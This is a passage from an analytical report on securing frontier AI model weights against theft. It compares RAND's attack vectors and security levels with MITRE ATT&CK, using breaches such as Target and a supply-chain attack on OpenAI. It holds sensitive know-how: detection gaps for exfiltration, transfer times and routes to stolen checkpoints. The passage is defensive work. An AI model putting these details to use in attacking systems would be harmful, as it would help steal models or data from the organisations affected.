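All three were parts of a single success. The zero-days might never have reached the isolated machines if no one had carried the malware in, and the malware might not have spread inside without the zero-days. Anyone who counted successes by vector would count Stuxnet three times. The operation is also little evidence of how often any one of these methods would work alone.

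Even a single vector can involve a chain. RAND's examples of individual zero-days include Operation Triangulation, in which attackers used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of Kaspersky employees. A price or score for one flaw would have understated what that attack required.

### The Target breach from start to finish

The 2013 theft of customer data from the American retailer Target appears under two of RAND's vectors. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) gives a much fuller account. The committee's staff compiled it from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, so some details are uncertain.

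| When | What the attackers did | What might have stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| At least two months before the breach | Stole a login from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor, probably with an infected email | Anti-malware software with real-time protection, which Fazio reportedly lacked |
| 12 November | Entered Target's network | A second sign-in check, which Target rarely required of small contractors |
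| 15 to 30 November | Put malware on a few tills, then on most of them | Better separation between the contractors' portal and the tills |
| 30 November | Installed malware to send the data out | Acting on the alerts from Target's security software |
| From 2 December | Sent out 11 gigabytes over two weeks | A list of approved destinations |

The attackers took details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers. Target learned of the breach on 12 December from the US Justice Department.

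The hardest step to explain is the middle one, from Fazio's login to the tills. The login was for billing, contracts and project management, and the Senate Commerce Committee couldn't establish how the attackers got beyond those systems. They may have used a default account in management software, but nobody could say how they got its password. The kill chain has no stage for this movement, so the committee's staff discussed it under installation.

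The Senate Commerce Committee's account of the Target breach describes a contractor's login to a business system and doesn't mention any attack on the ventilation equipment. RAND's entry under expanding illegitimate access agrees, describing attackers who compromised the contractor and used its access to reach more sensitive parts of the network. But RAND's entry under services and equipment says the attackers got in through Target's heating and ventilation system. If the committee's account is right, the breach would fit better under the vector for vendors with access to information. The difference matters to a company looking for lessons, because isolating its building controls would not protect a contractors' billing portal.

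The breach also shows how little a rating of one component can reveal. A director at the security company McAfee called the malware on the tills "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", while a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security called it "incredibly sophisticated". Criminals could buy the basic version for about $2,000. However sophisticated the malware was, the attackers also needed the contractor's login, a way to reach the tills and a security team that didn't act on its alerts.

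Target had passed an assessment against the payment card industry's security standard that September. It had firewalls, malware detection and tools to prevent data loss, so it would have scored fairly well on a checklist of separate defences.

The case is weaker evidence about the final stage of a weight theft, because copying a 2-terabyte model at 11 gigabytes every two weeks would take about seven years.

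### Two employee devices at OpenAI

A more recent chain reached an AI developer through its software suppliers. On 11 May 2026, a group called TeamPCP released malicious versions of TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building web applications. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that the group published 84 malicious files across 42 packages.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*, the attackers' code took over a machine while it was building a release, and TanStack's own system then published the packages, so the attackers didn't need a stolen publishing password. The attack compromised two OpenAI employees' devices, and the attackers took login credentials from OpenAI's internal code repositories.

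The chain apparently stopped there. OpenAI reports in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it found no evidence of access to user data, or of harm to its production systems, intellectual property or software. It began replacing the certificates that show its macOS applications are genuine, and asked users to update the applications by 12 June. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's findings.

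In RAND's terms, the attack began with outside code in the codebase and continued with exposed credentials. Stealing credentials counts as a success only if they give access to something that leads to the weights, so the same theft could succeed at one company and fail at another.

### Trees, graphs and flows

Security teams have several ways to describe chains, and all of them need more information than a list does.

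An attack tree, a method the security writer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, starts with the attacker's goal and divides it into steps. At some branches the attacker needs every step below, and at others any one of them is enough. The invented theft with two routes at each step becomes a tree with six methods at the bottom and a 42 per cent chance of success at the top. A team can draw such a tree on one page, but it has to estimate a probability or cost for each method. The simple calculation also gives the wrong answer if several methods depend on the same thing, such as one administrator's password.

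An attack graph shows how access to one machine or account leads to another. Software usually builds it from a scan of the network, a list of known flaws and a record of who has which permissions. The graph can reveal routes that nobody had thought of, perhaps including one from a contractors' portal to the tills. But the data have to be accurate and recent, and a network scan can't identify engineers who would take a bribe.

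Attack graphs can also become enormous. Early versions tried to include every possible state of the network, and the number of states doubles with each yes-or-no condition, so 38 conditions produce about 275 billion states. Later versions are much smaller because they assume that attackers never lose access once they have it. That assumption can be wrong in a long theft, when a restart or a password change may shut the intruder out.

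Attack Flow, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, is mainly a way to record what happened in an intrusion. An analyst links the attacker's actions in order and adds the conditions that made each one possible. Cunningham and Robbins (2026) argue in *Attack Flow* that a list of techniques can't show what enabled the next step or where a defender could have interrupted the attack.

The method could work with RAND's vectors. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Introduction* says that actions in a flow can come from a custom list instead of ATT&CK. Version 4, released in July 2026, also supports ATLAS. A company could therefore draw one flow in which a bribe, a stolen password and a command to an AI agent follow one another, even though they come from different catalogs.

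Few finished Attack Flow examples exist to learn from. Haase (2025), in *Update on Attack Flow*, counted 34 in the project's library in May 2025, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Example Flows* now lists 38. The list includes Target, SolarWinds, Uber and NotPetya, all of which RAND also cites, but it doesn't include Stuxnet or any theft of model weights.

Making a flow takes work because reports on an intrusion often leave the order of events unclear. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Best Practices Guide* tells analysts they may have to compare several technical reports to establish a timeline. They then choose a technique for each event and record how confident they are in it.

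Version 4 can use AI to draft a flow from a document in seconds. It can also suggest missing techniques, using a model trained on threat reports and detection data. An analyst still has to check the result. The suggestions will probably be less useful for weight theft because few public reports describe it.

This work helps defenders decide where to concentrate their defences. MITRE Engenuity's *Purple Teaming with Attack Flow* advises them to focus on the start of a flow and on its chokepoints instead of trying to defend against every technique. In the invented theft, blocking one of the two routes at one step reduces the chance of success from 42 to 28 per cent, and blocking both reduces it to zero. But a flow of a past incident records only the route the attackers took, so a step that looks like a chokepoint may have an alternative that they never needed.

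### Why a list is easier to check

An expert can read RAND's 38 vectors in a few minutes and point out what is missing. Checking chains is much harder because there are 50,616 possible sequences of three different vectors. Most of them make no sense, but someone would have to rule them out.

Omissions are also harder to notice in a diagram of a chain, because the arrows can make it look complete. Cunningham and Robbins acknowledge that a flow may lack techniques because the analyst left them out or nobody has detected them yet. For example, a diagram of the Target breach could show a single arrow from the billing system to the tills, which would hide the fact that nobody knows what happened between them.

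RAND's rule of assigning a defence wherever a vector scores above 1 reduces the harm from scoring vectors separately. A company that follows this rule protects itself against any reasonably feasible step, even if nobody has thought of the chain in which a thief would use it.

The rule works less well if combining attacks makes an apparently infeasible step possible. Experts who scored a vector 1 may have been thinking of the usual way to carry it out and overlooked a bribe or a stolen key that would make it much easier.

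A company can use the list to look for such combinations. After drawing a three-step route to its weights, it can go through the 38 vectors and ask whether each could replace any step or make it easier. That comes to 114 questions, which a security team can manage.

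## Which security decisions can each kind of list support?

RAND's catalog can help a company decide how much protection to require, because RAND scored every vector for every class of attacker. ATT&CK can't help with that decision, but it is much more useful for deciding what to detect. A company needs both lists for testing. Neither list gives a company a single number it can safely quote to a regulator.

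### How much protection to require

RAND introduces measures against an attack vector at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so defences against it start at SL3.

Contrary to the previous section, RAND does give percentages for the scores, in a note under the table. A score of 1 means a single attempt has up to a 20 per cent chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 per cent. Under the rule, a chance of up to 20 per cent counts as low enough to ignore, which is risky if attackers can try often. An attack with a 15 per cent chance of success will work at least once in ten independent attempts about 80 per cent of the time.

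Applying the rule to all 38 vectors gives these totals:

| Level | Vectors that first score above 1 | Running total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 10 | 10 | Social engineering; exposed credentials |
| SL2 | 5 | 15 | Individual zero-days; outside code in the codebase |
| SL3 | 14 | 29 | Bribes; extortion; eavesdropping |
| SL4 | 8 | 37 | Side channels; candidate placement; armed break-in |
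| SL5 | 1 | 38 | Military takeover |

The biggest step is SL3, which adds insiders and organised criminals as attackers. Nine vectors score 1 for every class up to OC3, although RAND gives eight in its text.

The rule sets the level at which a defence starts but not how strong it has to be, so it explains very little about SL5. The only new vector there is military takeover, yet SL5 is far more demanding than SL4. RAND calls for a completely isolated network and eight independent layers of security, compared with four layers at SL4 and two at SL3. OC5 attackers differ mainly in being better at things OC4 attackers can already do, with higher scores on 23 other vectors.

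RAND relied for the rest on its experts, who considered how measures interact and how many should back each other up. It revised the levels over several rounds of consultation. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the higher levels ranged from thinking that SL3 would already stop every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder OC5. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a limit in the low tens. A company deciding whether to pay for SL4 therefore has much less expert agreement to rely on than one deciding whether to pay for SL2.

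A company also can't use the scores to decide which attackers it needs to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their framework as a way to work out what a company would probably need if it wants to protect an insight against an adversary of a given capability. A company might choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights if it thinks adversaries are more likely to go after the weights.

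NIST chooses security controls based on the harm a loss would cause. Its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), a plan for adapting those controls to AI systems that make predictions, assumes a breach would have a moderate impact and starts from the matching set of controls. A company with frontier weights needs both NIST's approach and RAND's. Estimating the harm helps it decide which attackers it has to stop, and RAND's levels suggest how to stop them.

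RAND offered fixed levels because general frameworks, including NIST's, have moved towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. That makes the frameworks easier to adapt, but two companies can then define adequate security very differently. This matters more when the public would bear much of the harm from a theft.

Engineers can also use a level as a design target. Thiergart and colleagues chose SL5 as the target mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, because they reasoned that states would have strong incentives to steal such a company's models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings for running trained models, with strict partitions and hardware that passes data in only one direction.

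ATT&CK has nothing that could replace the scores. MITRE lists 178 groups and the techniques they have used, but it doesn't rank them by capability. A company that defends against every technique in one group's entry may still be vulnerable to that group, which may have unreported methods or adopt new ones. The techniques don't separate weak attackers from strong ones either, since an amateur and an intelligence service can both sign in with a stolen password.

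### What to detect

ATT&CK is far more helpful for writing alerts. Version 20 has 703 detection strategies for Enterprise, nearly one for each of the 706 Enterprise techniques and sub-techniques. According to MITRE, it also has 1,770 analytics, or about 2.5 per strategy.

MITRE's analytics, which are concrete detection rules, rely on records such as file access or network traffic, which MITRE sorts into 106 data components. RAND's attack vectors aren't linked to detection rules. RAND's security levels do require monitoring, including logs of all sensitive interactions at SL2 and automated anomaly detection at SL3, but a company still has to work out which events should raise an alert.

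*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence against counting how much of a large matrix has been covered, which people are also tempted to do when the matrix has detection rules attached. The paper examines the October 2022 rules of three commercial products that watch computers for signs of attack, and compares them with version 11 of ATT&CK, which had 191 Enterprise techniques.

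| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with ATT&CK labels | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Techniques with at least one rule | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Techniques with at least one high-risk rule | No risk score | 25% | 26% |

The last row matters because analysts are less likely to act on alerts from low-risk rules. Carbon Black rates severity instead of risk, and its most severe rules alone still provide 46 per cent coverage. The vendors assign these ratings themselves, so the figures don't show which product is best.

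Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any product. Virkud and colleagues read MITRE's descriptions to find likely reasons. For 21 techniques, they judged the suggested detection methods ineffective, often because of false alarms. Another 13 target systems other than the computers these products monitor, and 8 take place on somebody else's platform. Hardware Additions is also among the 53, because the products can't detect such low-level changes. Full coverage would therefore be a poor goal, since a vendor could reach it only by adding rules that don't work well.

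The gaps are especially bad for weight theft. Together, the three products had rules for 138 of the 191 techniques, or 72 per cent. But they covered only four of the nine Exfiltration techniques, which are the listed ways to send weights out, compared with 12 of the 13 for Privilege Escalation. Only one Exfiltration technique had a rule in all three products. A company therefore can't judge its coverage of weight theft from the overall figure, even if it has all three products.

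The labels are also inconsistent. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as particular malware or software flaws, that at least two products named in their rules. For 19 of these, no two products shared a technique label, and the labels matched completely for only one. Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for unusual use of nslookup, a standard tool for looking up internet addresses, but Elastic labelled the behaviour Command and Control and Splunk labelled it Exfiltration. An analyst at an AI company would probably respond much more urgently to the second label.

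Experienced analysts can accept this because both labels are defensible. It becomes a problem when a buyer treats the total as a measure of safety. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers took 90 per cent coverage to mean they were 90 per cent secure. MITRE staff also advised looking at how a product detects an attack instead of relying on coverage.

Virkud and colleagues compared rules and labels but didn't attack anything, so they didn't measure how many intrusions the products would catch. A product may also detect a threat with a general rule that doesn't name it. The rules are four years old, and MITRE has since rewritten its detection advice, so the percentages aren't a reliable description of current products. MITRE's newer analytics may help with nine of the uncovered techniques, for which the researchers found the earlier advice too vague, but they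 can't help much with an attacker who prepares on someone else's systems.

### What to test

A security test needs a starting point, a series of steps and a limit on what the testers may spend. RAND's vectors are good for choosing the starting point. Testers who begin with a bribed engineer's account will learn different things from testers who begin outside the company, but ATT&CK's labels may be the same for both tests. ATT&CK is better for planning the later steps, because its techniques come with examples of how real intruders used them.

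RAND also recommends more demanding testing at each level. At SL2, a company should get external reviews and reward people who report flaws. At SL3, it should hire an elite outside team, give it substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, and have it test insider threats. At SL4, testers should try to get weights out, both by hand and with automated tools. At SL5, they should also search for crucial flaws that nobody has reported yet.

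The SL4 tests are the most specific to weight theft. Governments run similar automated tests on many secret and top secret networks to check whether supposedly isolated machines can communicate with the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on such networks. If that is typical, a company that tests its cluster's isolation only once, when building it, can't assume the isolation will last.

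A test in which a company keeps the testers out is weaker evidence about its security than one in which they break in. RAND's OC4 attackers have the equivalent of up to 100 specialists working for a year with $10 million, and the leading states can run more than 100 such operations a year. Five testers working for a month would supply less than half a per cent of that labour. Access to the design and code makes up for some of the difference, since the testers don't have to discover how the system works, but stopping them still doesn't show that the company would stop an OC4 attack.

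Testing a technique only once has the same weakness on a smaller scale. A detection rule may recognise a popular tool for stealing passwords and miss another tool that does the same thing. Virkud and colleagues make the general point that detecting one procedure attackers use for a technique doesn't mean detecting the whole technique. Testers should therefore try several methods for the few steps that matter most, such as reading a checkpoint and sending it out. A company would learn more from this than from one easy attempt at each of 227 techniques.

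### What to tell a regulator or the public

RAND developed its levels partly to help policymakers judge companies' security plans. Voluntary company policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tie safety requirements to what a model can do. Such policies often defined a level by the attackers a model should withstand, but RAND found in 2024 that they did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. It offered its levels as a rough blueprint. Both companies have since revised their policies.

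The claim "We meet SL3" is less precise than it sounds. RAND says its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that experts may disagree about whether a real system meets the requirements. RAND also considered five settings in which a company has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public service and use on another organisation's machines. A company could protect weights well during training but badly during research. A useful claim would therefore name the settings it covers, the measures still missing and who checked it.

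The SL5 standard is easier to audit because its detailed requirements add to NIST's existing controls. In their threat model and architecture overview, Thiergart and colleagues take the security level and the description of attackers from RAND and don't use ATT&CK or ATLAS. They plan to map the standard to the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. An auditor who knows those requirements could then concentrate on what SL5 adds.

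The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force behind the standard, also uses RAND's levels in a public argument. It says current best practice falls short of SL5 and that, on the present course, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. The levels work well for this purpose because readers can understand the warning without knowing any of the controls.

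A regulator also needs to know why a company has chosen a control. RAND has published tables of AI security controls that give the reason for each one and the threats it reduces. The threats come from lists by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogs common software risks, and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. For example, RAND links five threats, including model theft, to a rule that only authorised users may reach a model's interface. A regulator can use such a table to ask what happens to each threat if the company drops the control.

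A company can't publish every detail of its defences, since that would help an attacker. It could give a regulator the full list of measures in confidence and tell the public only the security level, the settings it covers and the name of the outside tester. The public would have to trust the tester, but would learn more than from a percentage of ATT&CK techniques covered.

ATT&CK is more useful for disclosure after an incident. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends mapping evidence to ATT&CK techniques in security advisories, and other companies can then search their own logs for the same behaviour. If the intruder exploited a weakness that leaves no trace beforehand, such as a spare copy of the weights, the disclosure should also name the RAND vector.

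### A forgotten copy of the weights

Suppose researchers copy a checkpoint to shared storage for a two-week experiment and forget to delete it. The lists help with different parts of the problem:

| Question | Source | Answer for the forgotten copy |
|---|---|---|
| What is the weakness? | RAND's catalog | Additional, less secure copies |
| Who could exploit it? | RAND's scores | 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5 for OC1 to OC5 |
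| When does a company need a defence? | RAND's levels | SL1 by the rule; SL2 for the first measure that names copies of weights |
| Which actions should it detect? | ATT&CK | Data from Cloud Storage or Data from Network Shared Drive, then Transfer Data to Cloud Account |
| Which actions concern AI files in particular? | ATLAS | Discover AI Artifacts; AI Artifact Collection |
| Where can it still interrupt the theft? | Kill chain | Delivery, if the thief needs a stolen login; otherwise actions on objectives |
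| Which route should it test? | An attack flow | Stolen login, search of storage, reading the copy, transfer |
| How should it confine the weights? | SL5 standard | Isolated enclaves with a physical limit on outgoing data |

RAND's evidence for this vector comes from incidents involving other kinds of data, where protecting only the main copy would not have been enough. A thief stole a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had stored records of 17.5 million people. Attackers got into Uber's backups, which the company kept in a less secure environment than its main databases. In 2017, a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It contained details of security patrols and camera locations.

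The scores imply that even an amateur has a 20 to 40 per cent chance of exploiting such a copy at an average technology company, and that OC4 has a more than 80 per cent chance. Under the rule, defences should therefore start at SL1. But the only SL1 measures that would help are general ones, such as access controls and an attempt to encrypt the weights. Monitoring copies across the network starts at SL2. The experts may have considered the general measures good enough against amateurs. A company aiming only for SL1 would still be wise to search for copies, since a search costs little compared with the weights.

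ATT&CK covers a copy of the model's weights only once someone tries to take it, so the company has to search its storage for copies its researchers have made, looking for files with the size or format of a checkpoint. Records of new files may also reveal a copy when the researchers make it. A weekly search could leave a copy undetected for seven days, while a thief with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection needs only 4.4 hours to send out 2 terabytes.

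Once the company finds the copy, it can replace it with a fake. Nobody has a good reason to read an abandoned checkpoint, so an alert on the fake should produce few false alarms.

The company can test the whole chain with a harmless file that looks like a checkpoint. Testers put it where researchers keep temporary files, then use an ordinary researcher's account to try to find it, read it and send it out. They record how long the company's search takes to find the file, whether the account can read it, whether anyone responds to the alert and how much data leaves before something stops the transfer. If the account can't read the file, they should repeat the test with an administrator's account, because a thief might have one.

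Thiergart and colleagues require any system with direct access to the protected weights to stay inside the SL5 enclave. A forgotten copy is then most likely to be in the enclave or on one of the drives used for large transfers, so the company needs to inventory those drives as well as search its storage.

The company could report to a regulator how often it searches, which storage it searches, how many unauthorised copies it found in the past year and how long they had been there. Finding no unauthorised copies would be reassuring only if the search had also found the testers' file.
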